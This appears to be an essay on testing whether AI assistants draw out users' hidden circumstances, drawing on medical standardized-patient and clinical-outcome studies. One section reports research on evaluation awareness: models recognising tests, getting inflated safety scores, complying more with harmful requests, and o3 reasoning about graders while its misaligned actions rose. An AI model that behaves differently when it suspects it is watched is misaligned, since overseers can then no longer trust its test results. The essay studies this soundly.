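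The researchers looked for effects on real patients by comparing insurance claims from the practices that got feedback with claims from similar practices. Diabetes costs rose less at the practices with feedback. The researchers had predicted this because they expected providers to pay more attention to whether patients took their medication, but the actors saw no such change. The claims therefore don't confirm that the feedback worked in the way intended.

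### How often AI models recognize a test

AI researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model, as *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did. It showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which, using up to five differently worded questions. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would give 0.50. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

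Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model may never consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. Many of the tests were also short exam-style questions, which are probably easier to recognise as tests than a request for a letter.

Models rarely mention being tested unless asked. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. The rate depends on whether researchers read the full reasoning or a summary. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports clear signs of recognition in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning but 2.6% of the summaries.

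How often a model mentions being tested also depends on the test. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that, during one stretch of training, the share of o3's responses that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on tests of whether it would misbehave, but stayed at zero on tests of ability. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

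A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a pattern in the internal activity of six openly available models that partly separated test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of recognition, and the internal pattern barely predicted which responses did. Either the models recognise tests more often than they say so, or the pattern reflects some other difference between test prompts and real ones.

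### Whether recognition changes behavior

Most of the evidence on how models behave when they notice a test comes from safety tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. Those are correlations, but researchers have also altered models' internal activity to make them more or less "aware" of a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* uses this method and describes effects in both directions. A model may try harder to pass, or it may comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake.

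OpenAI's researchers likewise found that models reasoned about graders and monitors both when they behaved well and when they behaved badly. In one test, the researchers told o3 that a high score would block its release. Between a late stage of training and the released version, the share of responses with such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test about falsifying logs, both rates fell sharply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model that is good at spotting tests won't necessarily behave differently in them.

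Laboratories sometimes handle recognized tests the way the pharmacy researchers handled detected visits. Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model often said it was being tested, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. For a later set of case studies, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model hadn't said so, but acknowledged that this was far from enough. Such a selection can still include transcripts in which the model recognized the test without saying so. OpenAI included its alignment results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) but warned readers to interpret them alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

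### What could give a simulated user away

A designer can't rely on people to judge whether a simulated user is convincing. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared real and simulated users in coding sessions and picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, close to guessing. Software detects simulated users much more reliably. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports that trained classifiers separated real from simulated customers very accurately, even in conversations that people found as realistic as the real ones. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a judge distinguished even the most convincing simulated user from people about 89% of the time. However, these judges and classifiers were given the task of detecting simulated users, and an assistant helping with a letter may not be checking for them.

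Tidy wording is the most obvious sign of a test. GPT-4o-mini came last for realism among the simulated customers, and the researchers noted its long, well-written turns. Adding typing errors may not be enough to disguise a test. The abstract of *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* attributes recognition more to how plausible the task is than to how realistic the scenario is. That study used scenarios in which AI agents might misbehave, so its finding may not hold for ordinary requests.

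An assistant may also recognise a test of elicitation from its cue or from the user's reluctance to volunteer information. Real messages contain plenty of irrelevant remarks, but the resignation request contains only one unexplained detail, and it is important. A designer could add a few irrelevant ones. A user who answers every question about the permit precisely but never mentions it unasked may start to seem scripted. That pattern takes several turns to emerge, so it can't explain why an assistant asked its first question.

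The designer can check for both problems with Li and colleagues' method, which includes asking whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good response would look like. Several models could answer such questions about the opening message, with and without the remark about paperwork, and then about the whole conversation. If adding the remark is enough to make the models suspect a test, the remark needs rewriting.

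### Does a recognized test overstate everyday questioning?

An assistant that recognises a test of elicitation might ask more questions than usual, as the Sichuan providers did, and its score would then overstate how often it questions real users. In VagueBench, telling one model that it could ask questions made it do so far more often. A model that inferred that questions were wanted might respond similarly.

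But the assistant would have to recognize what the test was for, because most exam-style tests reward an immediate answer, and an assistant that merely suspects a test might ask fewer questions. The closest evidence is *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), in which exam-like wording made a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, reason longer about mathematics problems without consistently solving more of them. That resembles the village doctors who prescribed more drugs when they knew they were being tested, but reasoning longer isn't the same as asking the user more questions.

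None of these AI studies measured whether recognizing a test changes how often an assistant questions its user. The claim that recognition inflates elicitation scores is so far inferred from evidence on clinicians and from safety tests. Clinicians may have reasons for being less thorough that software lacks, and in safety tests recognition has shifted results in both directions.

A designer could measure the effect of recognition directly and fairly easily. Heidari and colleagues used pairs of prompts that began "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator" to find the internal pattern they studied. The designer could put the same lines before the resignation case, run it many times with each, and compare how often the assistant asks about the permit. A large difference would show that recognition could distort the score, while a small one would suggest little distortion,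 provided the assistant believed the lines.

Software also allows something close to an unannounced patient. Li and colleagues describe taking a real conversation, removing the assistant's last reply, and having another model write a new one. A designer could collect real opening messages that contain cues and see how often an assistant follows them up. This would measure only whether the assistant probes, because the user isn't there to answer and nobody knows what they were hiding. If an assistant probed cues much more often in scripted messages than in comparable real ones, its test score would be too high.

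### The ethics of testing in secret

Unannounced visits deceive the people they test. *Simulation-based education* notes that clinicians may feel betrayed when they find out, and may argue that agreeing months earlier doesn't amount to consent on the day. In some studies, clinicians never consent. Two ethics committees waived consent for *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, a study in two cities. They accepted that asking for consent while many of the providers were meeting one another could expose the actors and undermine the results, and that the risk to providers was minimal.

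*The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* gives the usual defense of deception, which follows an earlier analysis by Rhodes and Miller. In that analysis, deception can be justified if researchers protect subjects' confidentiality, keep risks to them minimal, and stand to learn something valuable. The German committee approved the pharmacy visits because the data were anonymous and nobody made audio recordings.

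Secret tests can also harm people other than the examinee. Actors risk unnecessary injections, so the Chinese researchers trained them to refuse invasive procedures. Visits can use up appointments, as the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs complained. *Secret shopper studies* therefore advises researchers who telephone to test access to care not to book any appointment that would take staff away from patients.

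The objection about appointments mostly doesn't apply to an AI assistant, but it does if the assistant can book one or pass the conversation to a human employee. A test can't damage the assistant's career or its trust in an employer. These studies don't address whether deceiving a model could wrong it in some other way.

Testing an AI assistant can pose a greater privacy risk than testing a clinician, because an actor's medical history is invented, while replaying real opening messages exposes what users wrote, possibly including things they hesitated to say. Those users need the protection of consent or careful anonymization more than the assistant does.

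Disguised tests could also teach assistants to suspect real users. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly if it thinks its actions have no consequences, and it can wrongly think this outside a test. Such mistakes seem rare so far. OpenAI's researchers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled from real use.

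## Whether test scores predict results with real people

Suppose an assistant scores 80% on a set of cases like the resignation letter, and a company with many foreign workers decides on that basis to let its staff ask the assistant for advice. The measurement theorist Michael Kane argued that a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. What needs defending is a particular use of its scores, and the defense is a chain of claims. The company is relying on four:

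- **Scoring:** The judge gave the conversations the marks they deserved.
- **Generalization:** The assistant would score about the same on other cases of this kind.
- **Extrapolation:** It would do about as well with real employees as with simulated ones.
- **Decision:** Letting it advise staff because of that score will do more good than harm.

With enough cases and good judges, a developer can support the claims about scoring and generalization without involving real users. The claim about extrapolation needs evidence from outside the test, and most of that evidence comes from medicine.

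### Exam scores and patients' complaints

Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's 20-case clinical exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practice in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, the regulators in those provinces had received 1,116 complaints about these doctors and, after investigating, retained 696 as valid. Doctors with low scores for communication had more of them:

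| Communication score | Retained complaints per 100 years of practice |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 4.26 |
| Second quarter | 2.92 |
| Third quarter | 2.68 |
| Highest quarter | 2.51 |

After adjustment for sex, specialty, country of training and province, the rate of retained complaints was 52% higher in the lowest-scoring quarter of doctors than in the highest. The difference between the groups is real, but it is little help in predicting complaints against any one doctor. A doctor in the lowest quarter could expect one retained complaint in about 23 years of practice, compared with one in about 40 years for a doctor in the highest quarter.

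The exam also had a data acquisition score for taking the history and examining the patient, which physicians marked with a checklist for each case. This score is closer to elicitation than the communication score is, and it had no relationship with complaints. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on it had 0.98 times as many complaints (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16), while a drop of the same size in the communication score was associated with 1.38 times as many. Noise doesn't explain the difference, because the data acquisition score was more reliable (0.66 on average, against 0.41).

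Tamblyn and colleagues suspect that the checklists covered too many things that doctors seldom get wrong. The written exam's section on clinical decisions, which tested only the critical steps in each problem, predicted complaints at least as well as the communication score did.

A simpler explanation may be that patients complain about what they notice, such as rudeness or a botched treatment. The man with asthma who leaves with a prescription he can't afford may never realize that the doctor should have asked about money. Complaints are therefore a poor test of whether a history-taking score predicts missed circumstances. User ratings of AI assistants have the same weakness, since the user who receives a gracious resignation letter will probably give it full marks.

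The study has other limits. Examiners scored communication in only three or four of the 20 cases, which probably made the link between communication scores and complaints look weaker than it is. The council that ran the exam also helped pay for the research, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. Ratings given during training can also predict complaints. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) found that among 9,340 American doctors, those with low ratings for professionalism and communication in their last year of training were more likely to draw complaints in their first year afterward.

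### Patients with hidden recorders

To find out whether attention to a patient's circumstances improves their health, researchers need to know what the doctor said and what happened to the patient afterward. In the 2013 study by Weiner and colleagues, patients at two veterans' clinics secretly recorded their visits with resident doctors, who had agreed to let some of their patients do this.

The researchers decided in advance what would count as a good outcome for each kind of cue. A patient with high blood pressure had a good outcome if the reading fell at all, and a patient who had been missing appointments had one if they attended the next. A coder who didn't know how the doctor had handled the visit then followed the patient's record for up to nine months.

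Outcomes were available for 157 of the circumstances that came to light. The outcome was good in 68 of the 96 cases (71%) where the doctor's plan took account of the circumstance, and in 28 of the 61 (46%) where the plan ignored it.

Part of that gap arises because the two groups had different mixes of problems. Patients who had refused something like a vaccine or a colonoscopy seldom had it later, whatever the doctor did (5 of 21), and they made up a larger share of the group whose circumstances the doctors ignored. Comparing only patients with the same kind of cue, using the published counts, reduces the gap from 25 percentage points to about 16, though this figure is rough because the groups are so small.

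The benefit also varied by problem. Among patients who had been missing appointments, 11 of 13 kept the next one when the plan fitted their circumstances, compared with 4 of 11 when it didn't. But all 17 patients with high blood pressure improved, including the five whose doctors had ignored their circumstances. This may be because an unusually high reading tends to fall by the next visit anyway.

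The study could count a circumstance only if it came up in the visit, which is its main limitation as a test of elicitation. If the doctor didn't ask and the patient didn't say, the researchers had no way to know that anything was hidden, so they left the case out. The study therefore compares doctors who used what they had learned with doctors who didn't, and provides no direct evidence about patients whose doctors never found out.

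The Department of Veterans Affairs turned the method into a feedback program, which Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) describe in *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*. Between 2017 and 2019, patients at six medical centers made 4,496 recordings of visits to 666 clinicians, who received regular reports on the cues they had followed up and the ones they had missed. Outcomes were good in 73% of cases where the plan fitted the patient's circumstances and 46% where it didn't, which closely matched the earlier study.

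We can use the larger numbers to guess how many relevant circumstances stayed hidden. Clinicians asked about 3,768 of 6,860 cues and found a relevant circumstance behind 57% of those. If the same share held for the other 3,092 cues, there would be about 1,780 more circumstances. Patients volunteered 821 of these, so roughly 950 would never have come up. The true number could be lower, because clinicians may have asked about the more promising cues.

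Feedback raised the share of known circumstances that clinicians addressed from 67% to 72%. Weiner and colleagues also report that hospital admissions fell from 19.0% to 16.5% among patients whose clinicians got the fullest feedback. They estimate that the program, which cost $337,242, avoided 987 admissions and saved $25.2 million. Emergency visits did not change.

The savings are hard to reconcile with the modest change in the clinicians' plans. If clinicians addressed five more circumstances in every hundred, and addressing one raised the chance of a good outcome by 27 percentage points, only about one more patient in 75 with such a circumstance would have done better. The feedback may have changed care in ways the coders didn't measure, or something else may have reduced admissions over the same two years. The researchers randomized the order in which four of the six centers moved through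 the program, which helps separate its effect from other causes, but four centers are too few to rule out local changes.

### Why the United States dropped its exam

Step 2 Clinical Skills, the American licensing exam with standardized patients, stopped in March 2020, when the pandemic arrived. Its sponsors planned to bring back an improved version within 12 to 18 months, but in January 2021 USMLE (2021), the program that runs the licensing exams, announced that it had given up. In a USMLE (2021) podcast, David Johnson of the Federation of State Medical Boards said "no one single factor" explained the decision. He mentioned the pandemic, the cost and perceptions of the exam's value. His colleague Chris Feddock described the difficulty of giving every candidate fair access to an online version.

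Students had objected to the exam from the start. *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021) lists their complaints. By 2020 the exam cost American students $1,300, and those who took it learned only whether they had passed in three broad areas. Nearly all of them passed, and most of those who failed passed on the next attempt, so by one estimate it cost $1.1 million to identify each American student who failed more than once. A 2016 petition against the exam gathered more than 16,000 signatures.

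There was also little evidence that the exam predicted anything. Two studies by the board that helped run it found modest correlations between some of its scores and later ratings of internal medicine residents. The link was "relatively weak" for communication, and the studies found none for data gathering. This fits the Canadian result, although supervisors may also not notice when a resident leaves a question unasked.

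Defenders answered that the public reasonably expects doctors to show they can examine a patient, and that the exam had made medical schools take clinical skills more seriously. If so, the exam itself could partly explain the high pass rate. *Can We Increase the Value and Decrease the Cost of Clinical Skills Assessment?* (2018) opposed ending the exam and argued that evidence for its validity already existed, but agreed that students deserved more feedback, lower costs and further research.

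In Kane's terms, the complaint about cost concerns the decision, and the complaint about weak correlations concerns extrapolation. An exam can predict well and still not be worth its price. Canada's exam had better evidence than the American one, but the Medical Council of Canada ended it a few months later, citing the pandemic and the difficulty of delivering it (*The MCC ceases delivery of the MCCQE Part II*, 2021). Tests of AI assistants are cheap enough to avoid most of the cost objection, but they still need evidence that their scores predict results with real people.

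NBOME (2026), the board that examines osteopathic physicians in the United States, is bringing back observed exams. Students from the class of 2029 onward will have to complete six observed encounters, which they can do at their own schools. Testing students at their schools answers the objections about cost and travel, but six is fewer than the 10 to 14 cases that Tamblyn and colleagues thought necessary for a pass-or-fail decision on communication.

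### When the public use the chatbot

The most direct evidence on whether AI assistants' test scores predict results with real people comes from a randomized trial of medical scenarios with 1,298 members of the public, published by Bean and colleagues in 2026. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the language models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated users predicted these failures poorly.

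Newer models have replaced the ones in the trial, so 34.5% isn't an estimate for today's assistants. But a model that already gets 94.9% right with the full case has little to gain from more medical knowledge. Whether newer assistants do better depends mostly on what happens in the conversation.

At least three things can go wrong there. The user may leave out an important fact, the model may fail to ask for it, or the model may give the right answer and the user may ignore it. The two headline percentages don't separate these, but transcripts can. Here is how a researcher might sort 100 conversations, with invented numbers:

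| What happened | Conversations | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| User left out a key fact and the model didn't ask | 30 | Better questions |
| Model asked, but the user didn't give the fact | 6 | A different question, or more trust |
| Model had the facts but named the wrong condition | 5 | Better medical reasoning |
| Model named the right condition, but the user chose another | 25 | Clearer advice |
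| User chose the right condition | 34 | – |

An elicitation test covers only the top two rows. If the model had drawn out every missing fact, at most 70 of these users would have chosen correctly, and probably fewer, because some of the 36 would have ignored the right answer too. A simulated user who always accepts good advice hides the fourth row. In the resignation script, the user always promises to check the permit after a warning, but a real user might skip the warning and send the letter.

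The table also shows why it is hard to divide the blame between users and models. When a user leaves out a fact and the model doesn't ask about it, that counts as an omission by both. Patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter, so in medicine most of the responsibility falls on whoever asks the questions.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the difference between a real person's account and a ready-made case the "preformulation gap". It proposes scoring how a model handles this gap, including whether it asks key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. These behaviors are closer than a diagnosis to what goes wrong in practice, but researchers would still have to check whether models with better scores leave real patients better off.

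### From actors to patients in a clinic

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) had matched or beaten primary care doctors in simulated exams with trained actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested a version of it with real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their urgent care appointments. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinic sent the transcript to the doctor. A physician watched every chat by video link and could stop it.

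None of the physicians had to stop a chat. Eight weeks later, the researchers worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. In the 98 cases they analyzed, AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis 90% of the time, and its first choice was right 56% of the time. Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinic doctors', without being told which were which. They found the overall quality similar but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

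The 90% figure isn't fully independent of AMIE, because many of the clinic doctors had read its suggestions before seeing the patient. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the record often contained only the doctor's judgment. Accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

Physicians who read transcripts of AMIE's conversations with real patients rated their quality higher than in an earlier simulated study, which had used an older model. Patients, however, rated AMIE lower than actors had, especially for trust. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a basic limitation of simulated exams. Actors don't have to disclose private medical information of their own, and people who doubt a system's confidentiality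 have a reason to hold things back.

The AMIE study shows that the system can take a history from real patients under supervision, but it deliberately excluded many of the patients with the most to hide. Two patients turned out during the chat to want to discuss something other than the reason for their visit in the clinic's records. One concern was about pregnancy and the other about mental health. The study's rules excluded both topics, so the researchers removed these patients from the analysis. The study also accepted only people with a single complaint who didn't need emergency care, and everyone knew that a physician was watching.

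The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether the chats improved anyone's health. It also tested only one system. To find out whether exam scores predict results in clinics, researchers would need to test several systems with different scores and see whether the better scorers also did better with patients. Brodeur and colleagues cite another study in which consultations became more efficient when patients talked to a language model before seeing a specialist, but a more efficient consultation doesn't mean the model found out what the patient was worried about.

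### Linking elicitation scores to outcomes

The closest evidence outside medicine comes from a trial by Pranav M R and colleagues, in which an assistant that had learned to question a simulated user also did better with real people describing photographs, though those people had nothing at stake. A study of real consequences could randomly assign people who are about to resign from their jobs to one of several assistants with known elicitation scores.

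The researchers would have to learn what each person left unsaid from a source other than the conversation. Otherwise they would repeat the problem in the veterans' studies, which didn't count circumstances that nobody mentioned. A questionnaire beforehand would work, but it might remind people about their permits. Asking straight after the conversation avoids that, and lets the researchers warn people before they send the letter if the assistant missed the danger. But after a warning, the researchers could no longer observe what would have happened without it, so for serious risks they could measure only what the person intended to do at the end of the chat.

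For each conversation, researchers would then record whether the user revealed the key fact, whether the assistant asked for it or the user volunteered it, whether the advice took it into account, and whether the user meant to follow the advice. They would also need users who have left nothing important unsaid, to measure how many needless questions each assistant asks and how many users give up because of them.

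Comparing assistants on later outcomes takes far more people than comparing them on disclosure. Suppose one assistant uncovers a hidden circumstance in 40% of the users who have one and another does so in 60%. Suppose also that uncovering it raises the chance of a good outcome from 46% to 71%, taking the figures from the 2013 veterans' study at face value. Among users with a hidden circumstance, 56% would then have a good outcome with the first assistant and 61% with the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting that five-point difference, researchers would need about 1,500 such users per assistant, or 15,000 users per assistant if one in ten has a hidden circumstance. Detecting the difference in disclosure would take only about 100 such users per assistant.

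The number of assistants also matters. With six assistants, a correlation of 0.8 between test scores and real results would have a confidence interval from about zero to 0.98. Comparing two assistants can show that the one with the higher score also did better with people, but not that scores predict results in general, even with thousands of users.
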